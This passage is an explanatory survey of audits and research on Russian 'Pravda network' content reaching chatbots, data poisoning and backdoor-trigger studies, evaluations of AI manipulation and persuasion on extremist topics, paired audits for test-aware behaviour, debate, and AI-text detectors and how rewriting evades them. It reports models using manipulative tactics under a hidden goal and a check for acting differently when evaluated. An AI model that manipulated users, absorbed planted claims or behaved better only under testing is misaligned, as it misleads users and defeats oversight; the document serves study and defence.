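The best-known suspected case of planted content is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Investigators concluded that its apparent aim was to flood AI training data rather than reach human readers.

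*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

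The NewsGuard researchers tested chatbots on 15 false claims. According to the German broadcaster DW, they presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed it was true, and as a request for text repeating it. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in another 18.2%.

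A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reported a much lower figure. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. By the researchers' count, all 34 were answers to the ten questions about narrow claims, such as details about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none were answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else, and that there was little evidence of successful grooming.

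Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, since planted pages have the best chance of working in a void. The researchers acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose. They also argue that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but looking for links can only detect grooming that works through retrieval, because a claim learned in training comes without a link. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim, so the other 17 got their claims from somewhere else. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the false answers, while Microsoft's Copilot supplied nearly all the Pravda links. The study can't show whether Gemini drew on training data, read other websites or simply made a mistake.

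### Why the audits disagree

More audits followed in 2026, with equally varied results. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. GDI deliberately chose questions in data voids. In December, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarised the largest audit by far, a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that generated its questions automatically.

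| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each put in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13, ten of them on narrow claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one Russian organisation | 3,000 from 5 models | About 17% supported the claim |
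| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false claims, each put neutrally and as if true | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, drawn from propaganda and from ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

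Scoring accounts for some of the differences. GDI's headline figures are much higher than those in the table because they count every answer that repeated the claim, which was 70% of answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and 71% from Mistral Large. The table counts only answers that presented the claim as true. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, which gives 20% and 34% of all their answers. NPR also used a strict standard, counting an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

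The wording of the questions also affects the results. A third of NewsGuard's prompts in 2025 asked for text that repeated the falsehood, which tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist more than whether it will mislead someone who asks in good faith. The academic researchers also criticised NewsGuard for choosing obscure claims, but obscurity alone can't explain the gap. They reused five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 160 of their 416 answers, and even if all 21 false answers had come from those five, the rate would have been only 13%. The prompts that asked for falsehoods probably contributed to the gap, along with differences in scoring and in the choice of chatbots.

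Both of these early audits were also small. Asking the same question 32 times is weak evidence about other questions, especially since most of the chatbots gave consistent answers. In the preprint of *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier work for using few questions and not explaining how they were chosen. With 6,000 questions, they found that chatbots agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time even when the questions came from propaganda, and even less often when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine. When the chatbots presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

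These results are more compatible than the headlines suggest, because audits of the same chatbot can report different rates depending on how many of their questions fall in data voids. If a chatbot presented a false claim as true in 30% of its answers to questions in data voids and 1% of its answers to other questions, an audit that asked only void questions would report 30%, while one with a tenth of its questions in voids would report 3.9%. Neither audit would show how often real users are misled, because nobody has published how often users ask void questions.

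The audits also can't show that the Pravda network caused the errors, since other sites carry the same claims. GDI tested this on a small scale by blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. Blocking cut the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 in one condition, 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking, but the result suggests that a claim can reach a chatbot by routes other than the sites investigators have identified.

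### Whether a few documents can change what a model believes

Much of the concern about training data comes from a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on data that included a small number of documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

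Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack. But the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model claim that Ukraine shelled its own monastery. The trigger phrase had almost no other text to compete with, much like a question in a data void, whereas a claim about the war has to compete with everything else written about it. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than consistently repeating a false claim in answer to many differently worded questions. Anthropic says the result applies to simple, low-stakes behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive post-training.

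Implanting a false fact in a model seems to take thousands of documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents that treated a false fact as true. The models typically began to accept it after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more. The Pravda network publishes 10,000 articles in about a day, so it could produce enough text. But that many articles on one claim would have to get past a developer's filters and then outweigh any reliable text the model also learns from.

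A study of Chinese state media offers better evidence that bulk publishing can influence models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

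The researchers then trained Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta, on some of the scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on random Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with this. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and English, human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models in 2026 and found the pattern remained.

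This is good evidence that state media can shift a model's tone, but weaker evidence that someone can plant a chosen falsehood. Llama 2 had already seen little Chinese text, so the new articles had little to compete with. Nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, since Chinese officials were writing for human readers. Those officials also had censors to remove competing views, whereas a network of websites aimed at English speakers can't control what others publish.

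Developers can leave known propaganda sites out of the training data, as the team behind TildeOpen did with Pravda. But a list of banned sites would miss most of the state's wording in CulturaX, because it had spread to other pages. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

### Many pages, one answer

In a feed or a list of search results, people can see that there is a lot of material, and they may notice that nine of ten results come from unfamiliar sites with similar wording. A chatbot combines the same ten pages into one fluent answer, so the user can't see how many pages repeated a claim or how few contradicted it. Planted content therefore fits definitions of manipulation as hidden influence better than a chatbot that openly lists 25 claims does.

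Links help only if people open them and they lead to the real source. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to read each answer to work out which sources Claude had used.

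Readers can also miss or misread a warning in an answer. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot waited until the sixth paragraph to say that it could not find official confirmation. In the 2025 academic study, about a third of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting its claims presented those claims among "conflicting reports". A reader could easily take this to mean that both sides had evidence.

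Combining many pages into one answer can also protect people, if the model judges the pages sensibly. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised a Turkish source for him, the only one that had debunked a particular conspiracy theory. In NPR's test, chatbots challenged false claims more often than conventional search results did. The test favoured the search engines, because a page of results passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it.

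The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries usually debunked the false claims, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not. The summaries may also reach people who never chose to consult an AI. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, and its users can't turn the summaries off.

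## Detecting misleading volume inside a conversation

People rarely notice when a chatbot's claims are inaccurate, so someone else usually has to check them. A researcher, a developer or a piece of software can do this afterwards using the transcript. They can also test whether the model produces manipulative responses, and under what instructions.

### How software counts and checks claims

Hackenburg and colleagues checked about 91,000 political conversations with an automated pipeline. It had four steps:

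1. GPT-4o read each message from the chatbot and listed the claims that someone could check. Its instructions were to skip common knowledge and to write each claim so that it made sense alone, with any place, date or source that affected its meaning.
2. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked for evidence on each claim and cited what it found.
3. The same model scored the claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and briefly explained the score.
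4. The researchers counted the claims in each conversation, which gave its claim density, and worked out what share of them scored above 50. They treated the rest as inaccurate.

The pipeline extracted 466,769 claims. One person who spent five minutes on each would need about 20 years of full-time work.

The results depend on some arbitrary choices. "Tolls cut traffic in Stockholm and in Milan" could be counted as one claim or two. The cut-off for accuracy also varies between studies. Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories classed a claim as false only if it scored below 40, so a claim that scored 45 would count as inaccurate in one study but not as false in the other. It is therefore safer to compare results within a study than between studies.

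### How closely the software matches professionals

To validate the pipeline, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages and score their accuracy. The software's results correlated with the average of the fact-checkers' results at 0.87 for claim counts and 0.84 for accuracy scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The professionals agreed with each other less closely, with correlations of 0.78 for counts and 0.67 for accuracy. The software's counts had a correlation of 0.93 with one professional's and 0.69 with the other's. People evidently differ over what counts as a claim, and we can hardly expect software to settle the question.

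These correlations probably overstate how well the pipeline does on ordinary messages. The researchers chose messages spread evenly from zero to ten claims and from very inaccurate to very accurate, and such wide variation tends to raise correlations. All the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, not the March 2025 version that made the most claims. Correlations also don't show consistent bias, so software that always counted twice as many claims as the professionals would still have a correlation of 1 with their counts.

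Even a good checker can be misleading when false claims are rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of true claims as false and misses 10% of false ones. If 30% of a chatbot's claims are false, it will flag 34%, which is close. If only 5% are false, it will flag 14%, and about two-thirds of the flagged claims will be true. The pipeline is therefore better at comparing large groups of conversations than at identifying which claims one user should reject.

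Another weakness of the search step is that it relies on the web, which propagandists try to fill with their own pages. In a data void, the checker may find only these planted pages and score a false claim as accurate.

### What checking by hand would take

In the most persuasive set-up that Hackenburg and colleagues found, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Assuming each claim takes five minutes to check, checking all 22 would take 110 minutes, about 12 times as long as the average conversation. Actual times vary, since checking a date may take seconds and finding out what a study concluded may take an hour.

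Most people would check no more than a few claims. If each claim has a 30% chance of being false, the chance of finding at least one falsehood in *n* random checks is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Claims checked | Time needed | Chance of finding at least one falsehood | False claims left among the unchecked, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 30% | 6.3 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 66% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 25 minutes | 83% | 5.1 |
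| 9 | 45 minutes | 96% | 3.9 |
| 22 | 110 minutes | Almost 100% | 0 |

Checking three of the 22 claims is a reasonable way to test whether to trust the chatbot, but it does little to show which claims are true. A user who finds a false claim may reject all 22, including the 15 or so that are accurate. About a third of the time, the three checks turn up nothing false, and the user may then accept six or so false claims along with the accurate ones.

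People can do better by checking the claims that matter most to the conclusion. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied how well AI models make this choice. In their game, MixTalk, one model (the sender) knows the facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car and writes a message about them. It may leave facts out. Another model (the receiver) can check some of the sender's claims, within a limited budget, and then has to estimate all the facts, including those the message omitted. The receiver's score is:

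−(error in its estimates) − *λ* × (cost of its checks)

Here *λ* sets the weight given to the effort of checking relative to accuracy. A good receiver stops when the likely reduction in error no longer justifies the effort of another check.

The researchers ran tournaments between five leading models. Models that were good at persuading as senders were often bad at resisting persuasion as receivers. Senders shifted between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out, depending on what the receiver could verify. Receivers did better when the researchers gave them written advice drawn from successful earlier games.

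MixTalk doesn't show how a receiver would cope with flooding, because every claim reduces the sender's payoff. A chatbot talking to a person faces almost no such penalty for adding another claim. Both players in MixTalk were also AI models, so the results don't show how people would spend a limited budget for checking.

### True claims that mislead

The toll chatbot would get a perfect score for accuracy because all 25 of its claims are true, even though they all support the same side. To detect this one-sidedness, a checker has to measure something other than whether each claim is true.

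One option is to measure omitted counter-evidence. Mahmud and colleagues do this in MixTalk by weighting each fact by importance and adding up the weights of the facts the sender left out. They can do this because the game has a fixed list of facts. In a real debate over a toll, someone would have to write the list and choose the weights, and supporters and opponents would probably disagree about both.

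Repetition is easier to measure. Software could group claims that make the same point in different words, then compare the number of separate points with the total number of claims. If 25 claims make only 15 separate points, the chatbot has repeated itself ten times. Repetition can mislead because people tend to believe statements they have seen before, but it isn't always a sign of manipulation, since good teachers also repeat things.

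A checker could also measure relevance. Kim and Kim did this and found that fewer than half of GPT-5's explanations were of the kind the question asked for. An answer about whether a toll reduces traffic may include true claims about the road's history, which make the answer longer without helping the user decide.

By these measures, the same toll conversation might contain no false claims, ten repetitions, five irrelevant claims and none of the eight main objections to the toll. The last figure would be the most useful to someone deciding how to vote. But a fair answer doesn't always give both sides equal space. For example, an accurate account of the moon landing can leave out most of the arguments that it was faked.

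Hackenburg and colleagues' pipeline includes none of these measures. Each would need its own validation, and professionals might agree even less about what an answer should have included than they did about accuracy.

### Attempts, success and instructions

Evaluations of manipulation can measure whether a model tries to manipulate people, whether the attempt changes what they believe or do, and whether anyone told the model to try. These results can differ, since a model may use manipulative tactics that don't work, or change people's minds without using any.

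*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured attempts at manipulation separately from their success. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided information. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers also instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of this group, and not to deceive people or invent misinformation with the other half.

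To measure attempts, the researchers had an AI judge look for eight tactics in the conversations about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when it did not.

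On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them, even though one used these tactics more than three times as often. On the other topics, the instruction to manipulate sometimes increased the chatbot's influence, leading more people to strengthen their existing view about the investments and more to switch sides about the supplements.

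People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to estimate how much a chatbot changes people's minds.

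None of the eight tactics concerns how many claims a model makes or what it leaves out. The judge could therefore find nothing wrong with the toll chatbot, even though Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion requires open goals. An evaluation for flooding would need to add claim density and omission to the list.

The 8.8% figure also doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people when nobody has asked it to persuade them, because Gemini had a hidden goal in both versions. Measuring that would require a third version with no goal.

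Google DeepMind uses these methods to test its models before release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI research. The company has set an exploratory capability level for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2026), meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

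### Willingness to persuade on harmful topics

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which measures only whether a model will try to persuade. One AI model is told to persuade, another plays the user, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 topics range from ordinary political controversies and conspiracy theories to clearly harmful aims, such as recruiting someone to extremism.

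On the clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in its first message 64% of the time, refused 28% of the time, and did neither in the remaining 8%. With other models as the judge or the simulated user, the rate of attempts ranged from 56% to 74%. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same judge scored both.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an update from FAR.AI, reports that even the most cautious of four leading models tested in August 2025 attempted persuasion on about a quarter of the clearly harmful topics. After FAR.AI told the developers, attempts fell sharply in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Among later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on these topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied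 with almost any request. A safeguard in one version of a model may therefore be missing from the next, and all three companies have since released newer models that would need testing.

Low scores on extremism are also weak evidence about whether a model floods users on ordinary political questions. The models tested in August 2025 attempted persuasion nearly every time on controversial topics, but a chatbot that argues for a toll on request has not necessarily done anything wrong. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test, includes a baseline without the instruction to persuade, so comparing results with and without it shows how much of the behaviour comes from the instruction.

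Simulated users may also make a model look more manipulative than it is with real people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in conversations with human participants. Because simulated users have no real opinions to change, tests with them can't measure whether manipulation succeeds.

### Benchmarks of manipulative chatbot design

Other tests check for dark patterns, which are design features that steer people against their own interests. DarkBench, from 2025, covers patterns such as flattery and tactics that keep people talking. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) reports that 48% of responses from 14 models to DarkBench's 660 prompts contained at least one dark pattern. DarkBench's successors try to measure actual harm more closely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one, ImpactBench, that uses long simulated conversations to examine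 what the model writes and estimate how it affects users.

These benchmarks mostly detect behaviour that keeps a user attached to a product. Prolonging a conversation gives a chatbot time to make more claims, but a high score on DarkBench doesn't show that the chatbot will make them.

Many of these evaluations use AI models as judges, but the judges miss some kinds of harm. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tested six leading models on recognising manipulative or harmful AI behaviour and found them consistently weak at spotting harm to people's autonomy. Some philosophers consider such harm the main thing wrong with manipulation, and it is the most likely harm in a conversation where every claim is true.

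### Paired audits

In a paired audit, an auditor asks a model the same question twice and changes one thing that should not affect an honest answer. This applies Jones and Bergen's idea that deception is strategic if it depends on instructions or rewards. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model has intentions.

As a first test, the auditor might ask the same model to argue for a toll and then against it, and run both transcripts through the claim-checking pipeline. If 5% of the claims are false on one side and 25% on the other, users who hear the second side are more exposed to misinformation. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, which allow the same comparison, the model was less accurate when it argued for conspiracy theories than against them.

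Reversing the stance also helps to measure omission, because the accurate claims from the case against the toll can serve as a checklist for the case in favour. If the model made 20 accurate points against the toll in one conversation and mentioned only two of them in the other, it left out 18 that it could have supplied. Nobody has to write the checklist from scratch, but it will miss anything the model doesn't know. A large gap doesn't prove manipulation, because one side may have better evidence.

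An auditor can also change who benefits from an answer and check whether the answer changes. Suppose the auditor asks a shop's chatbot 100 questions about products that have had a safety recall, each once about the shop's own brand and once about a rival's. In 25 pairs, the chatbot leaves out the recall only for the shop's brand, and in five, only for the rival's. It treats both brands alike in the other 70. If the brand made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to five would happen by chance in about one in 3,000 audits. The chatbot would be misleading customers by omission, even if everything it said was true.

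*cui bono chatgpt 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion* adapted APE to test whether GPT-4o steered users towards outcomes that favoured AI over safety. It used ten harmless and ten dangerous scenarios about AI safety research, and varied whether the model appeared to be in an evaluation or in real use. The author concluded that the model steered people but did not hide it, since hiding it would have meant steering them more in what looked like real use. Every kind of audit needs this comparison, because a model that behaves better during tests would pass them and still mislead its users. But with only 20 scenarios and one older model, the result is weak evidence about current systems.

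Outsiders usually can't see or change a company's hidden instructions, but they can change what the user says. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against whatever view of basic income the user held. An auditor could look for this by expressing opposite views from two accounts and then asking the same questions from each. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations in that experiment, so an auditor would need about 87 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Questions about jobs or taxes would reveal it sooner, but only an auditor who already suspected the topic would know to ask them.

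### Debate as a check on one-sided claims

A paired audit produces two one-sided cases without rebuttals. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge and rebut each other. Each has a reason to point out what the other left out, which could save the judge much of the checking.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. In early experiments, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Later experiments found that debate worked better than advice from a single AI when the debaters had access to a text that the judge did not. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently work better than having the judges answer alone.

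Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate helped 507 people judge more accurately. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One pair of statements concerned whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

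Another group talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one. They could ask it questions, as people do with a chatbot. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance, but they became more confident.

The gain from debate is less certain than it looks. People in the debate group started below 50%, partly because the researchers had chosen about half of the participants for their mistaken beliefs about the topic. If everyone had ignored the debate and flipped a coin, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. However, when the researchers combined this group with another that read debates before discussing them, 61.3% were right, which is much harder to explain by luck.

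People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. In the combined group, 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The experiment didn't test debate against flooding, because each debater could write only about 100 words per turn for three turns. Without such a limit, a dishonest debater could use the Gish gallop. Theorists also worry about obfuscated arguments, which are so long and complicated that an honest opponent can't find the flaw. Some have proposed more elaborate forms of debate to deal with them.

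Using debate to screen millions of conversations would also require AI judges, which were unreliable in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more judges didn't reliably help. Carro and colleagues had groups of three copies of one model discuss a debate until they agreed on an answer. The groups were right 44% of the time, compared with 49% for a majority vote before the discussion. The drop came mainly from groups in which the researchers had given most copies a correct belief about the topic beforehand.

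## Detecting mass-produced content and coordinated campaigns

An investigator examining large numbers of posts or web pages usually has only the finished text, whereas someone checking a chatbot's claims can work from a complete transcript. They may want to know whether AI wrote the text, whether it is false or worthless, and whether it belongs to a coordinated campaign.

Whether a text was written by AI, whether it belongs to a coordinated campaign, and whether it is misleading are separate questions. A researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl produced true and useful reports, with no campaign behind them. Chinese officials who posted patriotic slogans after a riot were running a coordinated campaign, but they wrote the posts themselves, and the slogans were hardly false claims. Someone who posts a mistaken warning about a medicine may have written it alone and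 without AI. A platform that removed all AI-written text would delete the bug reports but keep the slogans and the mistaken warning.

### How detectors recognise AI text

A language model mostly writes words it calculates to be likely, whereas people choose surprising words more often. Statistical detectors use a language model to measure how surprising a text's words are, a quantity called perplexity. Text on an unusual subject has high perplexity whoever wrote it, so Binoculars, a free detector, uses two models. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to the other. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text.

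Trained detectors learn to tell human text from AI text using many labelled examples of each. Pangram, a commercial detector with a free open version, works this way. Trained detectors can pick up habits of style that have little to do with probability, but they may fail on text unlike their training examples.

General-purpose chatbots can now identify AI-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written each of 860 documents. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Chatbots can also quote the passages they based their answer on, which lets a person check the reasoning, and the reasoning is sometimes bad. When Claude Opus 5.5 used a date in a text to argue that the text was too old to be AI-written, its accuracy on texts in which AI had put human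 ideas into words fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

### How often detectors are wrong

Desai and colleagues also ran a larger test on 36,427 documents. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on web pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine free detectors, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial ones on the abstracts of academic papers. The last column of the table covers only text written entirely by AI.

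| Detector and test | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1, Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 documents | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Desai and colleagues | 1 of 9,687 documents | 97% |
| Pangram 4, Visokay and colleagues | 2 of 20,100 web pages | About 87% |
| Open version of Pangram, Visokay and colleagues | 4.5% of English web pages | 72% |
| Binoculars, Visokay and colleagues | 3.0% of English web pages | 73% |
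| Binoculars, the best of nine, Shill and Nandi | About 1%, by design | 74% |
| Pangram 3.2, Karr and colleagues | 0 of 306 older abstracts | 97% |
| GPTZero, Karr and colleagues | 0 of 306 older abstracts | About 85% |

The best detectors now almost never mislabel a long English text as AI-generated when a person wrote it without AI. Some of this evidence has ties to Pangram, which employs one of Desai's co-authors and gave Visokay and colleagues free use of its detector. But the results are consistent across three research groups.

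Free detectors are much less reliable. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human text in a standard test set. At that setting, it flagged 4.5% of real web pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused more of them than the writing did.

Detectors can also fail badly outside English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors on Kazakh, and one of them wrongly flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, cites an earlier test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are out of date, but the near-zero rates in Desai and colleagues' test come only from English documents, so they don't show how the newest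 detectors handle writing in other languages.

### Edited, rewritten and short texts

Much of what people publish is written partly by humans and partly by AI. Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the wording of abstracts that researchers had already published. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags are correct if the question is whether AI changed the wording, but mistaken if the question is whether AI did the research.

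A detector's error rate depends on what counts as AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT as AI, but made many more mistakes when the researchers also counted texts labelled "mixed" as AI. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends building and testing each detector for a specific use, since a university and a social media platform may want to catch different things.

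People who want to avoid detection often can. When Karr and colleagues put the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts through a commercial rewriting tool, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Changes to a text can also cause false accusations. Shill and Nandi altered human-written documents in ways a reader would hardly notice, and some free detectors then flagged nearly all of them. Cleaning up the text before testing it reversed only some of these alterations.

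Short posts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. In Shill and Nandi's test, one free detector caught 72% of AI texts at full length but only 32% when cut to 50 words. Another detector wrongly flagged 61% of 50-word human texts as AI-written. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. Detectors could recognise the posts under typical research conditions, but did far worse when the posts came from a model that someone had trained further and kept private, as a serious propagandist might.

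If one of the best detectors flags a long English text, that is therefore strong evidence that AI helped write it. If the detector doesn't flag the text, that is much weaker evidence that a person wrote it, especially if the writer had a reason to hide their use of AI, as people who run influence operations do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an article on a Ghanaian news site that was garbled because someone had removed the dashes that often appear in AI text.

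### Why a good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong when what it looks for is rare, as with software that checks claims. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the posts from a campaign and wrongly flags 1% of all other posts. The table shows the results when a platform runs it on 100,000 posts.

| | 5% of posts are from the campaign | 0.1% of posts are from the campaign |
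|---|---|---|
| Campaign posts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Campaign posts flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 950 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But the second column has so many ordinary posts that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the whole campaign. If the platform deleted everything the detector flagged, it would remove about 11 ordinary posts for each campaign post.

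Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more of the campaign. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other posts, about 90% of its flags would be right even in the second column. Some commercial detectors seem to be this accurate on long texts, but their error rates are hard to measure precisely. A detector that makes no mistakes on 9,687 documents could still have a true error rate of about 0.03%, and then only three-quarters of its flags would be right.

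Requiring two different detectors to agree can also reduce false positives. On old web pages wholly or partly in English, the open version of Pangram wrongly flagged about 10% and Binoculars about 3%, but both flagged the same page only 0.3% of the time. However, requiring agreement also misses more AI text. Both detectors flagged only 58% of the AI texts in a standard test set, while each alone caught over 70%. Combining detectors works best when their mistakes are unrelated. Visokay and colleagues found that the two versions of Pangram tended to miss the same texts, so agreement between them is less informative.

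A detector that is too unreliable to judge one post can still measure how common AI text is. If researchers know its error rates, they can estimate the true share:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of AI text caught − false alarm rate)

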